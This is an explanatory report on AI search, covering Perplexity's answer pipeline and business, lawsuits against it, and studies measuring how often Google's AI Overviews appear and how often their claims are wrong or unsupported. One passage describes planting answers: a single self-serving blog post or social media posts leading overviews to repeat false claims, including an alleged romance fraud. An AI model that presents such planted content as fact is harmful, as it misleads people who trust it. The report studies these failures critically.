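In February 2024, a year after the relaunch, Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 and that search marketing would lose market share to "AI chatbots and other virtual agents". Its analyst Alan Antin called generative AI tools "substitute answer engines" that were replacing queries people might once have typed into a search engine. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* describes the forecast as aggressive, given how little Bing had gained in 2023.

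Gartner's announcement did not give a starting year, define "traditional", or make clear whether "by 2026" meant the beginning or the end of the year. These omissions matter little if the forecast is read most plainly, as being about the number of queries people send to search engines, because that number did not fall. In May 2026, Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) reported that its search queries had reached an all-time high in the previous quarter. In October, Pichai said queries were growing faster, year over year, than at any time in the past five years, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Google handles about nine in ten searches, so even if every other search engine had closed, the total would have fallen by only about a tenth.

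Google did not publish the number of queries behind either statement, and it has an interest in reassuring investors. What it counts as a query may also have changed. Someone planning a holiday in 2023 might have made one search and read five pages, while in AI Mode the same person might ask one question and four follow-ups. If Google counts each of these as a query, planning the same holiday now produces five queries instead of one.

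The forecast looks better if "traditional" search means search that returns only links. Suppose that Google handled 100 queries in early 2024 for every 120 it handles now. Gartner would be right if no more than 75 of the 120 were traditional, so AI would have to answer at least 45 of them, or 37.5 percent. That threshold is much easier to reach if every query that shows an AI Overview above the links counts as answered by AI than if only AI Mode queries count. Google says, however, that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users and that its queries have more than doubled every quarter since launch. Google does not publish the figures needed to tell whether AI answers reach the threshold.

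This second reading is generous to Gartner, because Antin was describing people who take their questions to a substitute for the search engine, and a person who gets a generated answer from Google is still using a search engine. Google's revenue from search and related advertising rose 12 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.3 billion, though some analysts had expected more. ChatGPT has taken some searches away from Google, but not enough to reduce Google's total. Gartner wrote in January 2026 that generative AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels".

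A publisher has more reason to prefer the second reading, since a question that Google answers in full may bring no visit, just like a question put to ChatGPT. But the two kinds of query are becoming harder to count separately. In May 2026 Google combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one service, so a person can now start with a page of links, read the summary above them and ask a follow-up in AI Mode, all in what most people would call a single search.

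## Perplexity: a company built only on answers

Perplexity opened to the public on December 7, 2022, a week after ChatGPT. Generated answers were its only product, so unlike Microsoft and Google, it could not pay for them with profits from other products.

Perplexity grew out of a disappointing Google search, according to *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google* (Kahn, 2025). Srinivas, a former OpenAI researcher, and his three co-founders had hired their first engineer, who needed health insurance. Srinivas asked Google which plan was best for a startup, but the top links were all advertisements or marketing pages written to rank well. The founders had already built a prototype that used a language model to summarize websites, and it gave a better answer.

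The prototype was still sometimes wrong. According to *What Is Perplexity AI?* (2026), a history by Taskade, which sells its own AI agents, the founders borrowed the rule that academic papers must cite their sources. Perplexity's answers therefore came with numbered links, which ChatGPT could not offer at the time because it had no access to the web. Srinivas called the product an "answer engine".

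### From question to cited answer

Suppose the founder of a five-person startup in Honolulu asks Perplexity whether the company has to offer health insurance. The right answer is yes, because Hawaii requires nearly every private employer to offer it to staff who work at least 20 hours a week. US federal law requires it only of employers with at least 50 full-time workers or the equivalent.

The system first analyses the question and rewrites it as one or more searches. It might look up the federal rules and Hawaii's rules separately. If it searches only for "small business health insurance requirements", it leaves out the state, which decides the answer, and it can return a wrong but well-cited "no" even if every later step works perfectly. Follow-up questions carry the same risk, because a search for "What about part-timers?" is useless until the system adds the subject and the state from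 the earlier exchange.

It then retrieves candidate pages from an index. *Perplexity at a Glance*, published by Perplexity's search software supplier, Vespa, describes combining keyword and semantic retrieval. Keyword retrieval looks for pages that contain the search words. Semantic retrieval represents each text as a list of numbers and looks for texts with a similar meaning, so a search for "startup" can find a page that only uses the word "employer". Either method can miss the page that matters. The crawler may never have found Hawaii's rules, or the site's owner may have blocked the crawler. The founder is unlikely to notice, because the answer doesn't show which pages are missing.

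The model does not need full pages, so the system splits them into passages and ranks those. Taskade lists authority, recency and relevance as the criteria, and they can conflict. A passage with last year's insurance premiums may match the question more closely than one with this year's, and may come from a better-known site. Splitting a page can also separate a sentence from its heading. "Employers with fewer than 50 workers are exempt" is true under a heading about federal law, but without that heading it could be wrongly applied to a company in Honolulu, where state law differs.

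The system puts the question, some instructions and the best passages into the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on while it writes. Srinivas summed up the main instruction as "You are not supposed to say anything that you didn't retrieve." This discourages the model from making things up, but it also means that if all the passages concern federal law, the model should not add Hawaii's law from its training. The context is limited, and every passage costs money to process, so the system always has to leave something out.

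The model can merge claims from different passages when it writes the answer. For example, federal law counts people as full-time if they work 30 hours a week, while Hawaii's threshold is 20 hours. A model given passages with both rules might write that Hawaii exempts staff who work fewer than 30 hours, which is false even though the state and the number both come from real pages. Instructions make such errors less likely but don't rule them out.

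The citations can be wrong too. A correct sentence about Hawaii may link to the page about federal law. Kahn judged that Perplexity's method reduced hallucinations and made them easier to spot, but did not eliminate them. Readers can catch a misplaced citation by opening the cited page, but this will not show them pages that the system missed.

### Renting the parts, then replacing them

Perplexity owned very little of this pipeline at first. It summarized search results from Bing and Google, according to Sacra's *Perplexity Rebuilding the Search Stack*, and paid OpenAI for each use of its GPT-3.5 model. Training a model could have cost tens of millions of dollars, which the founders did not have, and Srinivas expected models to become interchangeable anyway. Critics called the product a "wrapper", meaning an interface around another company's model. Alex Lang, an engineering lead at Perplexity,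 admitted in Gergely's *Taking on Google search* that "there was truth" in this at the time. Lang said the company wanted to reach users quickly, learn what they needed and only then build its own technology.

Perplexity began building its own index in late 2023. By September 2025 the index covered hundreds of billions of pages, and the company was selling access to it, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity unveils Search API for startups, enterprises, and agent builders* (2025). Perplexity also has its own language models, adapted from models that others had trained and released. Sonar, which handles standard searches, is based on Meta's Llama. For harder questions, Perplexity still rents models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three now sell cited web answers themselves, often for the same $20 a month.

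Perplexity's index may also be less independent of Google than it looks. Reddit accuses Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that collects data from websites, of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. MediaPost reported in *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) that a judge has allowed the claim to proceed. If Reddit is right, Perplexity still relied on Google to reach some of the pages its users wanted.

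### What an answer costs

Every answer requires a search and a model that processes thousands of words and writes new text. The prices Perplexity charges developers give a rough idea of the expense. A search costs half a cent, so splitting a question into three searches costs 1.5 cents. If the model then reads 10,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes 500, Sonar Pro, the more expensive of Perplexity's two main models for developers, would cost 3 cents for the reading and three-quarters of a cent for the writing. The cheaper Sonar would do both for about a cent. Perplexity's own costs are presumably lower than these retail rates, but the rates show why reading can cost more than writing and why the company works to make its models smaller. Lang told Gergely that Perplexity runs several models on every query, and that a model that answers faster also uses less computing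 power.

The company's 2024 results suggest a similar figure. Taskade cites a report by The Information that Perplexity had about $34 million in revenue that year and spent about $57 million on computing, models and web costs. According to Gergely, its queries grew from 2.5 million to 20 million a day over roughly the same period, which implies 3 or 4 billion for the year. On those numbers, Perplexity spent between one and two cents on each query and earned about one. The estimate is crude, since some of the spending may not have gone toward answering questions, but it is close to the "couple of cents" Altman mentioned in 2023.

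Google can limit this expense by generating answers only where they seem useful. Perplexity searches the web for every query, as eWeek's *Perplexity AI Cheat Sheet* explains, even when someone only wants a bus company's web address. It also has no large advertising business to pay for queries that bring in no revenue.

### Subscriptions, advertisements and publishers

Perplexity makes its money mainly from subscriptions. Its Pro plan costs $20 a month, and in July 2025 it added a $200 plan, Max, for heavy users. The company has also given away many subscriptions, including a free year of Pro through partners such as Samsung and PayPal, so its total number of users is a poor guide to how many pay.

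Perplexity charges subscribers a flat monthly fee, but its costs rise with every question. It has responded by limiting its expensive features, and free users now get one long research report a month. In June 2026, two customers filed a proposed class action accusing the company of selling fixed-term subscriptions and then sharply reducing the service partway through, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*.

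Perplexity also tried advertising through sponsored follow-up questions. Advertisers paid for a suggested question to appear below an answer, but the answer contained no advertising. The trials earned little. Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in late 2025 and dropped the product in February 2026, according to press reports cited by Taskade. More advertising might have raised more money, but it could also have put users in the position Srinivas had been in when he was looking for insurance.

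The sponsored questions had also funded Perplexity's publisher programme. When one appeared under an answer based on a partner's article, the partner received a share of the revenue. Partners included Time, Le Monde, the Los Angeles Times and Fortune, which published Kahn's profile. Taskade puts the total at more than 300. Perplexity's advertising business was small, so the payments were never likely to make up for lost visits, and they lost their original source when the company dropped the advertisements. Srinivas does not deny that publishers will lose visits, and told Kahn that Perplexity had been "very transparent" about it.

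### A browser of its own

Perplexity also had to reach people whose phones and browsers already sent their questions to Google. In July 2025 it launched its own browser, Comet, which sends questions typed into the address bar to Perplexity. An assistant in the browser can read open tabs, fill in forms and book travel. Comet was initially limited to Max subscribers but became free worldwide that October. Kahn reports that Perplexity also saw Comet as a way to learn about users' habits, as Google does through Chrome and Gmail. In August 2025 Perplexity had offered $34.5 billion for Chrome, almost twice its own reported valuation, but Google kept the browser.

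Comet avoids Google's default placement only for people willing to install a new browser, which is more trouble than changing the search engine in their current one. Perplexity has therefore also made deals with phone makers. Motorola agreed in April 2025 to install Perplexity's app on new phones, and an integration with Samsung's Galaxy S26 followed in February 2026. Both companies' phones run Google's Android. Srinivas has accused Google of calling potential partners whenever Perplexity was close to signing a deal. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, told Kahn that phone makers became more willing to negotiate after a US court ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search.

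In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet's assistant shopped on Amazon's site while presenting itself as an ordinary browser. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court overturned the order in August, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon has since filed an amended complaint.

### More revenue, fewer visits

On November 17, 2026, 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a Chinese newswire item, quoted Srinivas as saying that annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a single month, projected over a full year. It was about $200 million in September 2025 and over $750 million in August 2026. Even so, Google's search advertising brought in $1 billion every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

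The gap in usage is also very large, though harder to measure. Perplexity handled 780 million queries in May 2025, while Google's site had about 83 billion visits that month. One visit to Google can include several searches. Perplexity has not published a user count for 2026. According to Fast Company figures cited by Taskade, Perplexity's app had 26.2 million monthly users in August 2025 and 37.9 million six months later. Google's AI Mode alone has more than a billion monthly users. *3个90后创业4年，公司估值2000亿* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts Perplexity's user count at over 100 million but gives no source.

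Perplexity's web audience has shrunk. Visits to its site peaked at about 219 million in October 2025, according to Fast Company. Its share of visits to generative AI sites then fell from 2.5 percent to 0.9 percent by September 2026, according to Similarweb. Some of the fall in share may be due to the growth of ChatGPT and other sites.

Perplexity's revenue could rise while visits to its website fell because it had begun selling something other than answers. In February 2026 it launched Computer, an agent that carries out long tasks using a customer's files and apps, and charges for them in credits. Annualized revenue was below $250 million at the start of the year and had tripled by August, and 虎嗅网 attributes the jump to Computer. Higher-priced plans and sales to businesses probably contributed too, but Perplexity does not publish a breakdown. Since visits fell as revenue tripled, the growth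 probably did not come from answering more questions.

Investors have valued Perplexity more highly as it has grown. Its last confirmed valuation was $20 billion, in September 2025. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia was in talks to invest at a valuation of more than $30 billion, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Perplexity at over $30 billion valuation* (2026). Neither company had confirmed a deal by mid-November. In *Perplexity Wants a $30 Billion Valuation Before Its 2028 IPO*, Ehsan (2026) points out that Nvidia would be funding a buyer of its own chips.

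### The publishers' lawsuits

In June 2024, publishers began accusing Perplexity of taking their work, when Wired and the web developer Robb Knight found that its crawler was ignoring robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website. Crawlers are not required to comply with robots.txt, but Perplexity had promised to respect it. Forbes and the BBC threatened to sue, and others sued. All the cases below are in federal court in New York, and none has reached a final judgment.

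| Plaintiff | Filed | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones and the New York Post | October 2024 | The sides are exchanging evidence, after Perplexity failed to get the case dismissed or moved |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | September 2025 | The sides are exchanging evidence |
| Reddit | October 2025 | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| Chicago Tribune; The New York Times | December 2025 | No ruling yet |
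| CNN | May 2026 | Early stage, with Perplexity asking the judge to cut much of the case |

Most of the plaintiffs object to Perplexity copying their pages and to answers that reproduce or replace their articles. Dow Jones and the New York Post also say that Perplexity damages their trademarks by attributing false answers to them.

Perplexity says it aggregates information and does not plagiarize, and it called the Dow Jones allegations "misleading at best". In the CNN case it argues that it is not liable for the automated responses its answer engine gives to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. That argument is awkward for a company that markets its answers as reliable, although copyright and accuracy are separate legal questions. The Amazon appeal also depended on treating the user as the one who acts, but that ruling was about access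 to computers and does not bind the New York courts. If Perplexity loses, damages or licence fees would add to the cost of its answers.

### Could it survive alone?

In 2025 the Bloomberg analyst Mandeep Singh told Kahn that Perplexity lacked the scale to compete and that its best outcome would be a sale to Apple. Perplexity's annualized revenue has since grown about tenfold, so his view looks too pessimistic about the company, though it may still be right about answer engines. Perplexity lost money when answers were nearly all it sold, its advertising failed, and its fastest growth came after it launched an agent.

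Perplexity also depends on larger companies, some of which are its competitors. It has built an index and reduced its use of rented models, but it still needs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the most difficult work. In January 2026 it reportedly committed to spending $750 million over three years on Microsoft's cloud, or $250 million a year, which was about equal to its annual revenue at the time. A court order requiring Google to share some search data with competitors could help with the index, but not with the cost of models.

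A business that rents from competitors can be sustainable if its customers pay more than the rent. Perplexity's revenue suggests that many people and companies value its products, but no figures for its costs in 2025 or 2026 are public. They may appear before long, because Perplexity would have to publish audited accounts to list its shares in the United States. In June 2026 Srinivas planned to list the company in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports* (2026). By November he thought 2027 was possible (Dobler, *Srinivas*, 2026).

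## Google AI Overviews: how often they appear and how often they are wrong

Unlike Perplexity, Google already had an audience for generated answers. It launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and in Italy in March 2025 (Toniolo, 2026, *Affidarsi ai risultati dell’IA per le ricerche su Google*). For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo sent Google the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. Over that time, the number of countries with overviews rose from 7 to 229, though France, Turkey and China still had none. By July 2025, Google reported more than 2 billion users.

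Some of the first overviews, in May 2024, gave absurd advice, such as eating rocks for nutrients and gluing the cheese onto pizza. Those mistakes became famous, but most readers could spot them. Aral and colleagues also describe an overview that attributed a fourfold risk of infection to women who had had an abortion, when the study behind it had found that risk in women who had decided against one. Readers would have had to open the study to find the mistake, because nothing in the overview's wording hinted at it.

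### How Google produces an overview

Google shows an overview only if it adds something to the links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes Google as also requiring "high confidence" in the quality of the text. Google holds overviews back on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". It does not publish its thresholds, so outsiders can only infer them by running thousands of searches.

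If the query passes, a version of Gemini made for search writes the text, using Google's ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph. In the sample that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026, the typical overview cited eight pages. About 30 percent of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of links for the same query, although Google describes the cited pages as "top web results". Query fan-out may explain this, since a page can rank highly for one of the narrower searches but not for the question the person typed.

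The overview usually sits above the links. Advertisements can appear above or below it, but they were rare in the sample, which contained few shopping queries. Of the 7,583 results pages with an overview, 164 also had an advertisement, and on 39 of those the advertisement was above the overview.

### Which searches trigger one

Estimates of how often overviews appear range from about one search in seven to two in three. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 American adults and repeated their searches a few weeks later to see what Google showed. Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) recruited about a thousand Americans who used Chrome on a desktop and recorded their results pages live through a browser extension. Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, a public list of popular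 or rising searches.

| Study | Searches | When | All searches with an overview | Questions with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 68,879 by a panel of US adults | March 2025 | 18% | 60% |
| Aral and colleagues | 12,000 from existing collections of queries | 2025 | 67% in the US | 74% in seven countries |
| Agarwal and Sen | All Google searches by US desktop Chrome users | January–February 2026 | 42% | Not reported |
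| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries in the US | March–April 2026 | 13.7% | 64.7% |

The rates for questions are much closer together than the overall rates, which suggests that the studies differ mostly in what people typed. Only 7.6 percent of the trending queries were questions. Just over half concerned sport, and about two-fifths were two words long, a length that triggered an overview only 3.4 percent of the time. Queries that were not questions had a rate of 9.5 percent. The overall figure is therefore a weighted average:

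0.076 × 64.7 + 0.924 × 9.5 ≈ 13.7 percent

At those two rates, about 59 percent of searches would have to be questions to produce the 42 percent overview rate that Agarwal and Sen observed. That share seems too high for ordinary browsing, so everyday searches probably trigger overviews more often than trending ones do, even when they are not questions. Longer queries also trigger overviews more often. Among trending queries that were not questions, the rate was 9.9 percent for a single word and 38.7 percent for six words or more. The marketing software company Ahrefs found a similar pattern, with overviews appearing for about 46 percent of queries of seven or more words, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

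How often overviews appear also depends on the date. Aral and colleagues used the same queries in both years, so the rise they measured in the United States, from 42 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025, must come from changes at Google. The largest change was for Covid queries, where the share with an overview rose from 1 percent to 66 percent. They attribute this to the change of government in Washington, but the only evidence they give is the timing. Pew's figure of 18 percent is also almost a year older than Agarwal and Sen's 42 percent, so growth probably explains some of that gap.

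Overviews appear most often on questions that need the most explanation. In the trending sample, 84 percent of queries beginning with "how" triggered one, compared with 48 percent of those beginning with "who". Overviews appeared for 7.5 percent of politics queries and 26.6 percent of health queries, so Google does not limit them equally on every sensitive subject. The overall rate may rise even if Google changes nothing, because people are typing longer queries. UCLA Anderson Review reports that queries of six to nine words are growing fastest.

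### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how accurate the overviews were. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test language models. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI chose hard questions that at least one model had failed, and intended them for models without internet access. They include when Bob Marley's home became a museum and which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina.

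Oumi's software entered each question into Google and took a screenshot of the overview. If none appeared, it tried again after a minute, several times if necessary. It then collected the cited passages. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the passages supported each sentence. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

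The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85 percent in October to 91 percent in February, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that were ungrounded, meaning that the linked sources did not fully support them, rose from 37 to 56 percent. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 percent (0.85 × 0.63) to 40 percent (0.91 × 0.44), close to the 39 percent that Oumi reports for the February round.

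Groundedness was the stricter measure. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, but it counted as grounded only if every statement in it was supported, including details nobody had asked for. An overview that gave the right year for the museum and then added an unsupported remark about the garden would be correct but ungrounded. Longer overviews would fail more often simply because they contain more statements. Oumi also checked overviews only against the exact passages that the links highlighted, and acknowledges that Google's model may have used the rest of the page. This probably makes the ungrounded share too high, although readers who follow a link will also land on the highlighted passage.

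Some of the errors came from poor sources. Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Marley museum opened. It cited a Facebook post that did not mention the opening, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In other cases, Google found the right page and still got the answer wrong. An overview about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

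Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected version with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi answered that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That difference is small relative to an accuracy of 91 percent, but it could account for a third of the 9 percent of answers that Oumi counted as wrong.

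The complaint about unrepresentative questions is stronger, because a test made of questions that a language model has already answered wrongly will exaggerate how often overviews fail on easier ones. The test can still fairly compare October with February, because the questions stayed the same. Retrieval also appears to help a great deal. When Google tested Gemini 3 by itself, 28 percent of its answers were wrong, and the company says that overviews do better because they draw on search results first.

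An overview can also change from one search to the next. The Miami Herald notes that the same query may produce a right answer and then, seconds later, a wrong one. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for queries that came up on more than one day, and only 0.06 percent of the pairs had identical text. A reported error may therefore be gone when someone else repeats the search.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

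The Times article said Google was producing tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, a figure that other news outlets repeated widely. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is 51 million.

This figure assumes that every search shows an overview. If 42 percent do, it falls to about 22 million, and at Pew's older rate of 18 percent it falls to 9 million. The figure also assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA, which nobody outside Google has measured. If the true error rate were 2 percent and 42 percent of searches showed an overview, Google would produce about 5 million wrong answers an hour. The error rate would have to be under about 0.4 percent to bring that number below a million.

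"Tens of millions" is therefore near the top of the plausible range, but the true figure is very likely at least in the millions. The estimate could also be too low, because Oumi graded only the answer to the question and did not count false statements elsewhere in the overview.

### 98,020 claims

To avoid artificial questions, Xu and colleagues used popular searches. Every day for 40 days, their software collected trending queries in 19 categories and entered them into Google from a fresh browser with no search history. The software saved each overview, the pages the overview cited and the other links on the first page. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast then split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

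This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. The cited pages supported 89 percent of the claims, nearly always directly but occasionally in vaguer terms. Another 4.1 percent involved a contradiction. In most of these, a cited page contradicted the claim; for example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source described a flyby. In the rest, the cited pages contradicted each other. The retrieved text did not address the remaining 7.0 percent. One overview stated that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of its sources mentioned.

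These figures measure whether the cited pages support a claim, so a claim counted as unsupported may still be true. AXS, for example, may well have been selling Coachella tickets. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 automatic verdicts they checked, so the verdicts seem reliable for the text the software had. But the software did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, which may have contained some of the missing evidence. If those pages supported every claim they could, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. Weather forecasts were also a problem because the temperatures on the cited pages had often changed by the time the software read them.

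Oumi found support for only 67 percent of claims in its February test. Both results could be right, because the tests used different methods. Oumi used harder questions and looked for evidence only in the highlighted passages, while Xu and colleagues accepted evidence from anywhere on any cited page.

An 11 percent failure rate per claim sounds low, but an overview contains many claims. If each has an 89 percent chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all seven claims in a short overview are supported is 0.89⁷, or 44 percent. The chance of at least one flaw is then

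1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 56 percent

The overviews in the study were longer, with about 13 claims on average. If unsupported claims occurred independently, this would raise the chance of an overview having at least one to 78 percent. The actual figure was 58 percent. It was lower because overviews vary in length and because unsupported claims were concentrated in a few overviews, which left more of the others with none. In 64 overviews, the cited pages supported none of the claims.

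### Are the cited sources better than the links?

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about the credibility of the sources that overviews cite. Aral and colleagues rated websites with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that sorts publishers into credibility categories, and found that overviews cited more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues used a continuous score from 0 to 1, on which Reuters gets 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the links on the same page.

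Xu and colleagues suggest that broad categories hide differences between sites. But when they repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, overviews still scored higher, so the choice of ratings cannot be the whole explanation. The two groups also used different queries in different years, and Aral and colleagues searched from around the world. Neither result covers every source; in the later study, only 60 percent of the cited pages and 49 percent of the links had a score.

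How the overviews' sources compare in credibility with the search results depends heavily on how many links are counted. The first pages that Xu and colleagues collected had about 32 links each, and half of these led to social media and video platforms, which lowered the average. Few people read that far. The overviews' sources were slightly less credible than the first three links (0.736 to 0.753), and the gap was wider against the first link alone.

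*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that overviews cited for health questions with the top five links. The linked pages scored slightly higher on four of six measures of credibility. Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer hospitals, universities and government services.

Google's overviews probably draw on better sources than the results page as a whole, but not on better ones than the few links that most people look at. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the quality of an overview's sources and the share of its claims that those sources supported, so choosing more credible sites would not necessarily make overviews more faithful to their sources.

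### Conspiracy theories and planted answers

Source quality matters most on subjects that reputable sites rarely cover, where featured snippets also failed worst. *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) presents a study of two such subjects by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam. One was chemtrails, the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to alter the weather. The other was the 15-minute city, an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to monitor and confine residents. For a week in January 2026, the researchers collected results for neutral queries and for queries a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

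Most overviews rejected the conspiracy theories, but often did little more than call them misinformation. Google did better on chemtrails, an older theory for which it had already demoted some bad results after criticism in 2015. On 15-minute cities, 12.5 percent of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The wording of the query affected the answers, as it had when Google gave opposite snippets about whether reptiles make good pets. Believers' queries also brought up ranked links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Google responded that the "vast majority" of overviews are accurate and that it uses such examples to improve its systems. A Munich court has since held the company liable for false claims in overviews.

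People can also plant answers. Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, argued that anyone could become a "world expert" by writing a blog post that claimed the title. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, tested this with a post about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs. The post ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that did not exist. A day later, Google also listed him first and cited the championship. Google told the Times that its spam protections block the overwhelming majority of such material, and that most of these examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

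The method works because no other page contradicts the planted one. That can happen on searches people have good reason to make, as well as on rare ones like the search for journalists who eat hot dogs. In August 2026 US prosecutors charged an Oregon man, Daejon Love, over an alleged fraud in which he posed as a San Francisco 49ers player on dating apps and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women became suspicious and searched for his name. According to court documents quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026), search engines and AI tools "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of his own social media posts. Love then allegedly shared screenshots of a Google overview as further proof.

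A ranked list would also have shown those women Love's posts, but they would have seen that the claim came from Love's own accounts. The overview presented the claim as if it were Google's own and identified the source only in a citation.

### Health questions in September 2026

In a more recent test, from September 16 to 18, 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions, a much higher rate than in the other studies. The questions averaged 44 words, and longer questions are more likely to trigger an overview.

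The cited pages supported about 57 percent of the statements that had citations, plus or minus roughly 12 points, after correction for the automatic checker's mistakes. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that appeared on none of the cited pages. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues had found support for 95 percent of health claims, but from only 74 overviews on trending health queries, which were probably simpler.

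Judged against the physicians' lists, the overviews' accuracy was mixed. When a question called for emergency care, 95 percent of the overviews recommended it with suitable urgency, and 93 percent passed a general check for factual errors. The lists also named specific mistakes for 2,065 of the questions, and 22 percent of the overviews for those questions made at least one. One listed mistake was recommending a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Omissions were more common than false statements, and the overviews earned only 22 percent of the available points for completeness. That score is partly unfair because the lists were meant for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer. GPT-4.1 did the marking, but in a check it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other.

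Well-supported overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones, and those with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date, that Gemini may answer mostly from its training, or that it may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. If either of the last two is, the citations don't reliably show where the answer came from, and readers are wrong to take them as a sign of accuracy.

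Google changed the model again on November 12, 2026, when it began using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions in AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Stein (2026), in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, promised more nuanced answers and better ways to discover links. All the tests described here predate this change, so current error rates may well be lower. The citations may not have improved, though, because after the last upgrade that Oumi measured, answers were more accurate but their citations supported them less well.

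### What would a reader of links get wrong?

Judging whether a 9 percent error rate is good or bad requires comparing it with how often people reading ranked links would be wrong. The Decoder pointed out that the Oumi test had no such comparison. Xu and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues compared the sources of overviews with ranked links, but not the answers people would have taken from each.

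The closest thing to a baseline comes from China. For *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) entered 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search records into Baidu, Bing and Sogou early in 2026. All three show generated summaries as well as links. To estimate what a person would learn from the links, the researchers simulated a lazy reader, who accepts the first listed page that gives a definite yes or no, and a more diligent one, who takes the majority view of the first three such pages.

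When the links and the summaries gave a definite answer, both were right about three times out of four. The links gave definite answers more often, so they score better if every failure to answer counts as an error. By that measure, the lazy reader was right on 62 to 72 percent of questions, depending on the search engine, and the summaries on 56 to 61 percent. But a summary that leaves the question open does less harm than a false answer, though it may be less useful than a correct one. The links and the summaries each gave wrong answers to about a fifth of the questions.

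Readers of links also did much worse when the true answer was no. The lazy reader was right only 32 to 45 percent of the time on those questions, compared with at least 88 percent when the answer was yes. Reading more pages hardly helped. The pages that match a question about a false rumour may mostly repeat it, as with the supposed Obama coup.

These numbers do not apply directly to Google, because the questions and websites were Chinese and language models both determined the correct answers and judged each page. Simulated readers also do not account for which sites people trust, while a real reader may skip an anonymous forum for a hospital's website. Still, the results make it doubtful that ranked links would have given people the right answer nearly every time.

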